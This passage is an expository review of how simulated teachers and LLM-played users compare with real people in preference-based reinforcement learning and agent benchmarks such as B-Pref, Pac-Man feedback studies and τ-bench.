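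#### Which failings did harm

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an older preference-learning method. Both usually did fairly well when the answers were correct, even if the teacher skipped questions or declared ties. Both often did badly when the teacher chose at random or made mistakes. On the harder walking task, with the four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better results than the perfect oracle.

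Ties may help because they show that two options are nearly equal, which a forced choice hides. A perfect oracle gives the same answer for totals of 5.001 and 5.000 as for 50 and 5, so the learner is trained to score the options differently in both cases. A tie would train it to give the first pair similar scores.

Cheng and colleagues later tested PEBBLE with most of the same teachers. The table shows PEBBLE's average score on the two-legged walking task and its success rate at pressing a button.

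| Simulated teacher | Walking score | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 877 | 100% |
| Ties | 931 | 100% |
| Skipped questions | 904 | 100% |
| Short memory | 763 | 99.8% |
| 10% mistakes | 749 | 93.1% |
| 30% mistakes | 431 | 22.0% |

Each figure is an average over a few runs, and some of the walking scores varied widely, so the small differences near the top of the table mean little. Frequent mistakes did much clearer harm. PEBBLE did far worse with 30% mistakes than with 10%, even though it received twice as many answers in the 30% test.

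Mistakes are so harmful partly because the learner's formula assumes that errors happen mainly when two clips have similar scores, whereas the mistaken teacher reverses easy and difficult answers equally often. Suppose the learner has correctly scored one clip ten points higher than another, and the teacher picks the worse one. The loss is about 10, compared with 0.7 for a pair with equal scores. Training therefore changes the reward function most in response to the most obvious mistakes.

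Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each simulated teacher may not accurately represent a person. They chose the 10% error rate instead of measuring it, and it may be too low for novices. When Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, the students disagreed with an expert-written reward on nearly 40% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, because the students may have had different ideas of a good backflip.

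Lee and colleagues also used B-Pref to compare ways of choosing questions. With the four-legged robot, PEBBLE learned better from pairs whose answers were hard for its reward model to predict than from random pairs, even though the simulated teacher called more of the hard-to-predict pairs ties. People may judge such pairs less reliably, as with labels near a category boundary, while a perfect oracle would still get them right, so the best questions for an oracle may not be the best for a person.

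#### Scripted users in 2026

Researchers still simulate teachers with B-Pref's failings. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a way to group users with similar tastes so that a company can offer a few robot policies instead of one for each person. The method is meant for devices such as powered exoskeletons, where checking a separate policy for every user would be costly.

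The method was tested on 30 scripted users. Each user has its own weights for three qualities of movement and labels a clip "good" if the clip's weighted score exceeds 0.5. For example, a clip might score 0.4 for energy efficiency, 0.7 for stability and 0.9 for a regular gait. A user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives it 0.54 and labels it good. A user with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives it 0.48 and labels it bad.

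To make these users more realistic, Kim and colleagues adapted B-Pref's five failings to single clips and applied one at random to each label. The two noise levels changed 16% and 28% of the labels. The new method generally served the scripted users better than the alternatives, including with noisy labels. No people took part, and the researchers leave real preferences and physical robots to future work. The scripted users disagree with one another, unlike a single oracle, but each has a fixed taste that three numbers describe completely.

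### Five ways people differ from an oracle

B-Pref's teachers answer comparisons. Huang and colleagues built a similar model for "good" and "bad" feedback, which a teacher can also delay or leave out. It has five settings:

- **Frequency** is the share of actions that receive feedback.
- **Delay** is the time between an action and the feedback on it.
- **Strictness** is how good an action must be to earn praise.
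- **Bias** is a tendency towards praise or criticism.
- **Accuracy** is how well the feedback matches the correct judgement of each action.

A researcher can start with a perfect oracle and change these settings without rebuilding it. For example, the program can simulate a positive bias by skipping some of its criticism.

#### The taxi simulation

Huang and colleagues tried the settings in Taxi, a grid world in which an agent must pick up a passenger and drop them off. The oracle was a fully trained Q-learning agent. The learner combined TAMER with Q-learning and trained five times for each setting, for 2,000 episodes each time. They varied one setting at a time and kept the others the same as in the perfect oracle.

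Learning slowed when feedback was less frequent, later or less accurate, but the oracle's strictness had a larger effect. The learner did best when the oracle praised only the best action. As the oracle accepted worse actions, the learner did worse, until it couldn't learn the task at all. This makes sense in a task with one goal, because the third-best move may be a step in the wrong direction.

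Bias made surprisingly little difference by the end of training, except when the oracle never criticised anything. It mattered more during the first 250 episodes. Huang and colleagues suspect that the small environment and long training gave the learner time to recover. A robot taught at home may not have that time, because its teacher is unlikely to sit through 2,000 episodes. More than half of the teachers in Loftin and colleagues' experiments rarely commented on wrong actions, which is close to the one form of bias that did lasting harm.

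#### The study with 22 people

Huang and colleagues then measured the same five qualities in people. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 34 on a university campus, almost all with little or no experience of robots, and excluded two who did not follow the instructions. Participants watched a robot arm try to lower a cup over a small ball-shaped robot, and pressed one button for good actions and another for bad ones. They gave feedback for 20 minutes on ten attempts. These attempts came from five recordings, so the arm was not learning from the feedback.

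Next, participants watched a simulated teacher give feedback on the same task and adjusted five sliders until it taught the way they thought they had. This gave the researchers two descriptions of how each participant taught, one from the button presses and one from the sliders.

The button presses showed that no one behaved like the oracle. About half of the participants gave no feedback on some actions, and everyone took time to respond. Around 90% had a slight positive bias, and most were more lenient than the oracle.

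Participants often overestimated how close to perfect they were. Seven set their delay to 0.01 seconds or less, and eight set their accuracy to at least 99%. The table shows how closely the slider settings followed the measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order on both, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Bias | 0.63 |
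| Accuracy | 0.33 |
| Strictness | −0.01 |
| Delay | −0.15 |
| Frequency | Not tested |

Only the correlation for bias was statistically significant. With 22 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant, so the result for accuracy doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. Huang and colleagues did not test frequency because the slider went no lower than one comment per action. Thirteen people chose that minimum, and five said in interviews that they might have gone lower.

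One participant described tolerating failed catches early on to let the robot explore, then giving more negative feedback to make it catch faster. No single slider position could represent this strategy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes differences between people but not changes within one person over time.

#### What the formulas count

The accuracy formula wrongly counts silence as an error, because it divides the number of actions that received correct feedback by the number of all actions. Suppose a robot takes ten actions, six of them right. A teacher praises five of the right ones, criticises two of the wrong ones and says nothing about the other three. All seven comments are correct, but the formula gives an accuracy of 70%. A teacher who is always right but comments on only half of the actions scores 50%, the same as someone who comments on every action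 by tossing a coin. Some of the participants' apparent errors were therefore actions they did not comment on.

Silence also affects bias. As printed, the formula is

$$\text{Bias} = \frac12 + \frac12\left(\frac{\text{praised actions}}{\text{all actions}} - \frac{\text{right actions}}{\text{all actions}}\right)$$

For the same teacher, the formula gives 0.45, which indicates a slight preference for criticism, even though this person commented on most of the right actions and only half of the wrong ones. The researchers describe the first fraction as the share of comments that were positive, but using that share would give 0.56.

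The printed formula for strictness is harder to defend, because it can give a very strict teacher and a very lenient one the same score. It ranks the available actions from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then averages the mean rank $r$ of the praised actions and the mean of $1-r$ for the criticised ones. Suppose a robot takes each of five possible actions once. A teacher who praises only the best scores (1 + 0.625)/2, and one who criticises only the worst scores (0.625 + 1)/2, so both get 0.81. If Huang and colleagues used the formula as printed, this could explain why people's own reports of strictness were unrelated to the measured values.

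Adjusting an oracle to match measured behaviour doesn't require these particular formulas. But Huang and colleagues did not test whether an algorithm that does well with the adjusted oracle also does well with the people the oracle imitates.

### When the teacher and the learner share a formula

A test with a simulated teacher can be circular. If the simulated teacher generates its answers from the same formula that the learner uses to interpret them, the learner's main assumption is true by construction. Success then shows that the learner can recover the right numbers when people behave as assumed, but it doesn't show whether people actually behave that way.

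Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, provide a clear example. Their method learns from several teachers and estimates how far to trust each one. In the first set of tests, simulated teacher $k$ prefers clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_k(R^*_A-R^*_B)}}$$

where $R^*$ is a clip's true total. The value of $\beta_k$ is 1 for a reliable teacher, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for an adversarial one, who tends to prefer the worse clip. The learner uses the same formula, with its own estimates in place of $\beta_k$ and $R^*$. It also builds its reward from the same kind of mathematical function as the true reward. It has to find the numbers, but the researchers have already given it the correct form of the answer.

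One of the earlier two clips shows two steps towards a door, and the other shows two steps away. A person would almost certainly prefer the first, but an oracle that compares totals rates them equally. A learner that assumes people compare totals makes the same mistake, so a test with this oracle can't reveal it.

Adding noise only partly solves the problem. B-Pref includes a random-choice teacher that follows exactly the formula PEBBLE fits, as well as short-memory and mistaken teachers that depart from it. But in all these tests, the ground-truth reward determines which answers count as correct and how the final agent is scored. If a person preferred a slower, more graceful movement that earned fewer points, the benchmark would count that preference as an error and any agent that learned it as a failure.

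An algorithm can also look better than its rivals because the simulated teacher matches its assumptions. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one version of the learner assumed that its teacher was right 80% of the time. It gave the best result in the comparison when that was true, but performed poorly when the teacher's actual accuracy was different. A version that estimated the teacher's reliability did well throughout. A test with only the 80% teacher would have favored the less robust version.

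#### What a circular test can still find

A test that favours the learner can still expose problems. PEBBLE often performed poorly with B-Pref's random-choice teacher, even though that teacher exactly followed the formula PEBBLE assumes. An algorithm that fails when its assumptions are true is unlikely to work when they are false, so a failure in such a test is stronger evidence than a success.

Hosseini and colleagues found a serious weakness in this way. If a teacher prefers clip A to clip B, either A is better and the teacher is reliable, or B is better and the teacher is adversarial. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust estimate leaves the learner's predictions unchanged. The learner can therefore fit the answers perfectly and still learn to pursue the worst behaviour.

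The outcome depended on the learner's starting values. The table shows how often the learner learned the reward in the right direction in 200 runs with each group of four simulated teachers.

| Teachers | Large random starting rewards | Starting rewards of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 18% | 100% |
| Three reliable, one adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| One reliable, three adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

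When all the rewards start at zero, the first update follows the majority of informative teachers, and later updates reinforce that direction. Large random starting rewards favour an arbitrary direction before the learner has seen any answers. Hosseini and colleagues tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial teachers in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the learner found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered adversarial ones, but failed when adversarial teachers were in the majority.

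Finding this boundary with people would be almost impossible, because researchers would need hundreds of groups with known proportions of adversarial teachers, and a true reward to show which direction was right. The simulation reveals a bad choice of starting values that would probably cause problems with people too, but it doesn't show how often real teachers are consistently adversarial or whether their answers fit the formula.

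Metcalf and colleagues compared simulated and human answers and reached a similar view. They consider simulated teachers suitable for developing preference-learning methods and testing which components matter, but warn that conclusions about how well the resulting agents perform don't carry over directly to people.

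## Tests that compare simulated teachers with people

The most direct way to check a simulated teacher is to train the same learner with feedback from the simulated teacher and with feedback from people, then compare the results. In some of these experiments people have done worse than the simulated teacher, and in others about as well or better.

### Pac-Man with 26 people and an oracle

Policy shaping treats each comment as fallible evidence that an action was right. Griffith and colleagues had tested it only with simulated teachers. Cederborg and colleagues tried it with people, whose feedback they expected to be useful but not as good as an oracle's.

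The researchers recorded five-minute videos of themselves playing Pac-Man until they won or died. Twenty-six volunteers from a university campus played the game for five minutes, practised on one video and then judged two more, each on a different board. Pac-Man paused after every move to give the volunteers time to press one key for "correct" or another for "bad".

The oracle judged the same moves by comparing them with those of a Q-learning agent that always won. It gave no feedback on moves that had never come up in the agent's training.

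Each set of feedback guided new Q-learning agents through 1,000 games, in which a win was worth 500 points. Every agent eventually learned to play perfectly, so the researchers compared average scores over all 1,000 games, which are higher when an agent learns sooner.

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People's feedback raised the score by twice as much as the oracle's on the first board and by more than three times as much on the second. The researchers found that the oracle had criticised moves that led to a win by a different route from its own agent's. People could approve of either route. The oracle was more reliable when only one move would escape the ghost, which helps explain why it was still better than no teacher.

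People may also have done better than the oracle partly because they commented on more parts of the game. An oracle built from an agent that learned to avoid part of the board can't comment on moves there. People did not comment on about 30% of moves, but Cederborg and colleagues don't report the figure for the oracle.

The fixed videos made the comparison fair, because no teacher could get better data by leading the agent into more informative situations. But since nobody taught a live learner, people could not reward improvement or stop praising a learner that had mastered the task. Those habits might have reduced their advantage with a live learner.

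### Counting teachers and counting runs

Cederborg and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of ±1.1 and ±4.0 points for people's scores on the two boards. These are very narrow for 26 teachers because the researchers trained 30 agents on each person's feedback and counted all 780 runs as separate observations. Repeated runs measure how much luck affects an agent that learns from a given set of feedback, but not how much the average would change with 26 different people.

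A more cautious calculation uses the published standard deviations, 15.4 and 56.9. If all of that variation came from differences between teachers, the intervals would be about ±6 and ±23 points. People led the oracle by 18 and 41 points, so their advantage would still exceed these margins.

A bigger problem with the oracle's scores is that all 100 runs used feedback from a single oracle. Another round of Q-learning might have found a different winning route and produced a better or worse teacher, and the experiment can't show how much that would have changed the scores.

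### What silence meant

After the first two videos, Cederborg and colleagues told participants that the study was really about silence. They told half that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The participants then judged mirror images of the same two videos, which repeated the moves but looked different.

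| What people heard about silence | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 462 | 413 |
| It will mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| It will mean "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval removed most or all of their advantage over the oracle. They may have praised less because the instructions now told them to press "correct" only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action. This effect is less certain than people's lead over the oracle. Only 13 people received each instruction, and the two groups differed by 12 points on the first board and 39 on the second, less than the roughly 14 and 44 needed to establish an effect by the same cautious calculation.

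The researchers also varied how the agents interpreted silence. Agents learned best when they counted silence as "good", even when the feedback came from people who had been told it would mean "bad". This seems to conflict with Loftin and colleagues' finding that more than half of trainers rarely commented on wrong actions, so their silence was a sign of disapproval.

Both findings can be true if most of the moves are good. Suppose a video contains 80 good moves and 20 bad ones, and the teacher is silent after 20 of the good moves and 10 of the bad ones. Silence follows half of the bad moves but only a quarter of the good ones, so silence is evidence that a move is bad. But 20 of the 30 moves followed by silence are good, so a learner that treats all 30 as good is right about two-thirds of them.

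Cederborg and colleagues found signs of this in their data. Agents trained with every move in the videos labeled "good" did better than agents trained with every move labeled "bad", so the moves were better than random play. Their result therefore doesn't establish what people meant by silence, and the same rule could reinforce mistakes in a beginner agent that moves at random.

### Pac-Man with a live learner

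Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had ten volunteers teach a Pac-Man agent while it was learning. Each person completed five runs of 30,000 games each. Because a run took between an hour and an hour and a half, the researchers asked for feedback on only about 1% of the training, mostly near the beginning. Agents again learned better from people than from an oracle built by Q-learning, which gave its feedback during the first 1% of games.

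Yu and colleagues also attribute this to the oracle's single winning strategy. For example, people sometimes moved towards the ghost to reach food sooner, which the oracle seldom recommended. But this explanation fits their system less well, because each piece of guidance marked one action as right and all the others as wrong, so a person could not approve two good moves at once. People must have recommended different moves at different times, or better ones.

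The volunteers beat a perfect oracle in one game but were less helpful in Cart-Pole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. A simulated teacher that guided 1% of steps, and was deliberately made right only 80% of the time, helped agents learn faster than they did alone. Guidance from people helped only slightly. Yu and colleagues blame the mental effort of judging a continuously moving pole.

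### Several good strategies or low standards

In the taxi simulation described earlier, learning got worse as the oracle accepted more actions, while in Pac-Man accepting more actions seems to have helped. The difference is in which actions the teacher accepts. In the grid world, suppose the door is two cells up and two to the right, each step loses one point, and there is no discounting. Moving up or right then has an action value of −4, and moving down or left has a value of −6. A teacher who approves both "up" and "right" gives the learner a choice of good routes, but one who also approves "down" rewards it for moving away from the door.

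The taxi oracle relaxed its standard by accepting actions further down its ranking, whether or not they were any good. An oracle could instead approve every action whose value is close to the best available:

$$Q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this rule accepts "up" and "right" and rejects the other two moves. When only one move escapes a ghost, it accepts only that move. Such an oracle would probably be a fairer stand-in for the people who taught Pac-Man, but none of these studies tested one, and it would need accurate values even for routes that the trained agent seldom took.

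### People and programs judging the same clips

*Preference Transformer* (2023) compared preferences from a program that picks the behaviour with the higher total reward with preferences from people, who were the researchers themselves. They used each set of answers to train three kinds of reward model, then used those models to train policies from recorded behaviour. The first number in each table cell comes from the program's answers and the second from people's. For the walking robots and the maze, scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. For the robot arm, the numbers are success rates.

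| Reward model | Walking and hopping robots | Maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up separate moments | 79.6 → 62.4 | 26.3 → 20.2 | 77.3 → 72.8 |
| Remembers earlier moments | 85.6 → 71.0 | 39.0 → 24.3 | 73.4 → 68.7 |
| Remembers, and gives key moments more weight | 80.1 → 83.7 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 77.6 → 74.7 |

The first two models did worse with people's answers than with the program's in all three groups of tasks, while the third did about equally well with both. People considered context that the program did not account for. In one maze comparison, the program chose a four-legged robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped onto its back, while the person chose the one still on its feet.

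The simplest model works by the same rule as the program, which gives it an advantage in a simulated test. For the walking and hopping robots, the three models finished within 6 points of one another with the program's answers but 21 points apart with people's. A researcher who tested only with the program would have chosen the second model, which came a distant second with people. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because one hopping dataset with very variable results accounts for about three-quarters of the simplest model's 17-point fall.

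A later comparison found a smaller gap. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, VOTP. In its main tests, VOTP starts with ten answers per task and infers thousands more from how similar the videos are. The average score was 78.6 with a program's answers and 75.5 with people's. (These averages cover the seven datasets in the paper's table, although its text mentions six.) Most of the difference came from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Across the other six, the average gap was less than a point.

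Expertise does not explain this pattern. Robotics researchers who worked on *Preference Transformer* gave the answers for the walking dataset. Four people from outside robotics gave the answers for four tasks with a robot arm, where average success was 67.2% with their answers and 67.6% with the program's.

The average scores make simulated and human teachers look more alike than they were, because the learning algorithm partly imitates the recorded behaviour whatever answers it receives. When Luu and colleagues set every reward to zero, the algorithm still averaged 54.2 on these seven datasets. The simulated teacher's answers therefore added about 24 points, and people's answers added about 21. On the walking dataset where people did worst, the score with zero rewards was 100.7, so people's answers may have lowered the score.

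The comparison also leaves out a hopping dataset. Luu and colleagues found the program's answers ineffective on this dataset, even in large numbers, and used human answers for it in their main tests. Including it would presumably have made people's answers compare better with the program's. But *Preference Transformer* reports good results with a program's answers on the same dataset, so the failure may depend on the details of training. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of reward model and learning algorithm did much worse with a program's answers than with people's, while two other methods gave similar results with both. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) warns that results with human answers can also vary greatly with the experimental set-up and the number of annotators.

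#### Agreement with the true reward

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found that a reward learned from people's answers can mislead a robot even when those answers nearly always agree with the true reward. The researchers compared clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, and their answers matched the true reward on 97.6% of the pairs they decided. The robot then searched for plans that the learned reward scored highly. It opened the drawer in all 20 runs when the search favoured high scores gently, but in none of 20 when the search favoured them more strongly, because the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. When the reward was learned from 500 simulated answers instead, a strong search failed in 9 of 20 runs.

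The result was reversed in another task, which involved sliding a plate. A strong search scored 1,066 points with human answers and 499 with simulated answers to the same comparisons. A strong search can exploit small errors in a learned reward, and which errors matter may depend on the teacher and the task.

At the other extreme, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people contradicted the true reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another, both from a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen. The paper treats this as noise and shows that several methods get worse as the share of wrong answers approaches 50%. But random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time, so unless the datasets are small, 60% suggests that people were applying a different standard.

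### When people came close to the simulation

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* proposes a way to learn rewards from ratings and tests it with eight people, who rated clips of simulated robots. They chose their own scales, with between 4 and 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar total rewards. Agents trained on these ratings still did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings in the task used for the comparison, which was to move a robot arm to a target and keep it there.

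The method can tolerate a lot of variation because better clips only need higher ratings on average. The study also made it easier for people to agree with the program. Participants learned, for example, that slow, controlled movement was better than fast, unstable movement, and that staying near the target was better than reaching it and leaving. They could replay clips and skip any they were unsure about, and seven of the eight had backgrounds in computing. People who had to work out the goal for themselves might have produced a larger gap.

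People may also make up for giving less feedback by choosing where to give it. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) compared an oracle with a single human adviser. Without advice, the agent earned a total of 698 points. When it treated advice as certain, it earned 9,900 with the oracle advising on every state, 9,768 with the person advising on only 10% of states, and 8,051 with the person advising on 5%. With uncertainty set to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent earned 6,121 points from the person's advice on 10% of states, more than the 5,216 it earned from an oracle's advice on 20%. One adviser is too few to show what people generally do, but a test with an oracle that advises on every state can overstate how much advice an agent needs.

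Even when simulated and human teachers produce different scores, a simulation may correctly predict which of two methods is better. One new rating method beat an older one with both simulated and human ratings. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface that lets users compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs. The group interface did better with simulated users, and expert users also trained better agents with it, with an average reward of 1,043 compared with 648 for pairs. It did better in seven of the ten sessions with experts, but if the two interfaces were equally good, it would still do better in at least seven about 17% of the time. The experts were also given a rule for breaking ties and told how often to follow the system's suggestions, which made them more like the simulated users.

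### Labelling under time pressure

In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (2023), Tegen, Davidsson and Persson tested whether people label pictures of cats and dogs, which are easy to tell apart, as reliably as a simulated user who is always correct. They gave 18 volunteers less and less time per image by showing one, three, six or nine pictures on a screen for four seconds. With nine, people had less than half a second for each.

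Each position on the screen had its own classifier, which started untrained and was shown 30 pictures. Once it had enough examples, it preselected an answer, which the person could change. If the person ran out of time or did nothing, the system stored the classifier's guess as a correct label, so any wrong guesses became training data.

With one or three pictures at a time, classifiers trained by people were about as accurate as those trained by the simulated user. With six, they started out less accurate but had caught up by the end. With nine, they were clearly less accurate. The accuracy of people's labels also dropped at six pictures and dropped further at nine.

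Tegen and colleagues also tested a version that hid pictures when the classifier was confident, showing only 62% of them. Its final accuracy stayed fairly stable as the number of pictures grew, while the version that showed every picture became steadily less accurate. A simulated user who is never rushed does not benefit from seeing fewer pictures, so a test without people could easily miss this advantage. Some of this advantage may have come from practice, because people used the version that showed every picture first at each level. The levels also always went from fewer pictures to more, so tiredness may have added to the effect of time pressure.

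### What predicts the gap

The evidence is most direct for two causes of the gap, time pressure and the learner's assumptions, because researchers varied them while comparing people with simulated teachers. People did worse than the simulated user when they had too little time to judge. They also did worse than the program when the reward model shared the program's rule for judging clips, but most of that gap disappeared when the reward model could use context.

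Other conditions are inferred by comparing studies. People are likely to do better than an oracle when a task has several good solutions and the oracle accepts only one. Both Pac-Man studies suggest this, but neither varied the number of solutions or tried a second oracle. People are likely to do worse when good behaviour is hard to see, as in Cart-Pole. Clear instructions probably bring people's answers closer to a program's, although none of these experiments compared clear instructions with vague ones. A lack of technical training may matter little in tasks that almost anyone can judge, but the best evidence for this comes from only four people, who taught VOTP's robot arm.

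Whether simulated teachers do better or worse than people also depends on how researchers measure success. Most of these experiments graded the learner by the same reward that generated the simulated answers. This is reasonable in Pac-Man, where winning is the goal for both people and the program. In other tests, such as B-Pref, this measure penalises any preference that the written reward leaves out.

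## Language models as simulated users

To test systems that talk with people, researchers often have a language model play the person, because a formula that can pick the better of two clips can't hold a conversation. They write a prompt with a goal, a profile of what the user knows and prefers, and rules of conduct, such as keeping answers short. The model then exchanges messages with the system under test until the model ends the conversation.

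One widely used test of this kind is τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and an online shop. In one task, the user wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the user wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent can look up and change orders. Afterwards, a program checks whether the shop's database ends up as it should.

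The prompt fixes some things that a person would decide during the interaction. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user can't decline its goal, because the researcher has set its willingness in advance.

### A user who may not invent preferences

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which asks about a person's tastes, turns the answers into written rules such as "always serve drinks cold", and uses the rules to choose between possible actions. In the simulated tests, Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. Its prompt contained a complete profile and instructions not to invent any other preference. If a question went beyond the profile, it had to say something like "no strong preference".

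A fixed profile lets researchers mark every choice as right or wrong. But a person asked about snacks might say "it depends", or ask for healthy ones and then want crisps. In this study, vague answers and changes of mind appear only in the prompt for a hostile user, who contradicts the profile on purpose. Neither prompt describes an honest teacher who is still working out what they want.

Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested CLIPR with 30 people. The table shows how often three systems chose the preferred action in kitchen and household tasks. GATE asks open questions and keeps the transcript instead of writing rules, and CIPHER learns from corrections.

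| Requests | Teacher | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Simulated | 94.6% | 100% | 73–75% |
| Familiar | People | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| New kinds | Simulated | 97.6% | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| New kinds | People | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CIPHER was the weakest with both simulated users and people, but the best system for familiar requests differed. GATE's lead in simulation was equivalent to less than one of the 14 requests, so the more important failure is that the simulation did not show CLIPR's 14.5-point lead with people. People's vagueness may explain only part of this difference, because GATE had up to 15 turns with the simulated user but could ask people only five questions. The researchers used a fixed preference profile across the three systems, so even the study with people did not test changing tastes.

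### Praise for everything

Simulated users also give feedback differently from people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups asked an assistant for help planning trips, meals or gifts, or learning a skill.

The simulated users gave purely positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations. People gave no feedback in 71.7%, purely positive feedback in 25.1%, and some criticism in 3.3%. Simulated users also promised to follow the advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people. People talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. This could account for some of the difference but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

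A learner whose teacher praises every answer can't tell good answers from bad ones. It also gets no practice at interpreting silence, which was the most common response from people.

### Measuring the gap with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated user with 451 people living in the United States. Three people role-played the customer in each of 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

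The researchers combined six comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators, and for people compared with one another.

| Component | What it compares | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much detail users give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
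| Clarification | Questions and expressions of doubt or certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Each of the first four components averages several features. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

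$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of only 6.7. For outcomes, the researchers group tasks by difficulty, calculate the average gap in success rates in percentage points, and subtract it from 100. They treat the average difference in ratings similarly.

The index compares averages, so a simulator can score well without resembling any particular person. It can also score well on outcomes while sounding quite unlike people, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

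#### Higher success and kinder ratings

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. One of those four sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

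Success rates may be higher partly because simulated users are unusually helpful. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human user typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, answered the same request in full sentences and finished in three turns.

Language models also tended to give higher ratings than people had given the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18%, but its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's own check had marked as failures. The higher success rates with simulated users therefore show that the agent passed this check more often, not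 necessarily that it would satisfy more customers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a human user by telling it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

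The human side of the comparison also has limits. Participants were acting out someone else's problem, and the researchers used a language model to remove conversations with poor role-playing. This filtering may have excluded some of the confused or careless users who give agents the most trouble.

### Different simulators and different speakers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also used τ-bench, but only its shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first tested the agent with four simulated users on all 115 tasks. Its success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A researcher who tested two agents, each with a different simulator, could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the agents.

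The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 tasks. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34. Its last column gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with that group and with a simulated user, across six levels of difficulty.

| Participants | Agent's success | Average gap from simulation |
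|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. The difference between the two American groups was clearer, especially among people over 55. In that age group, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

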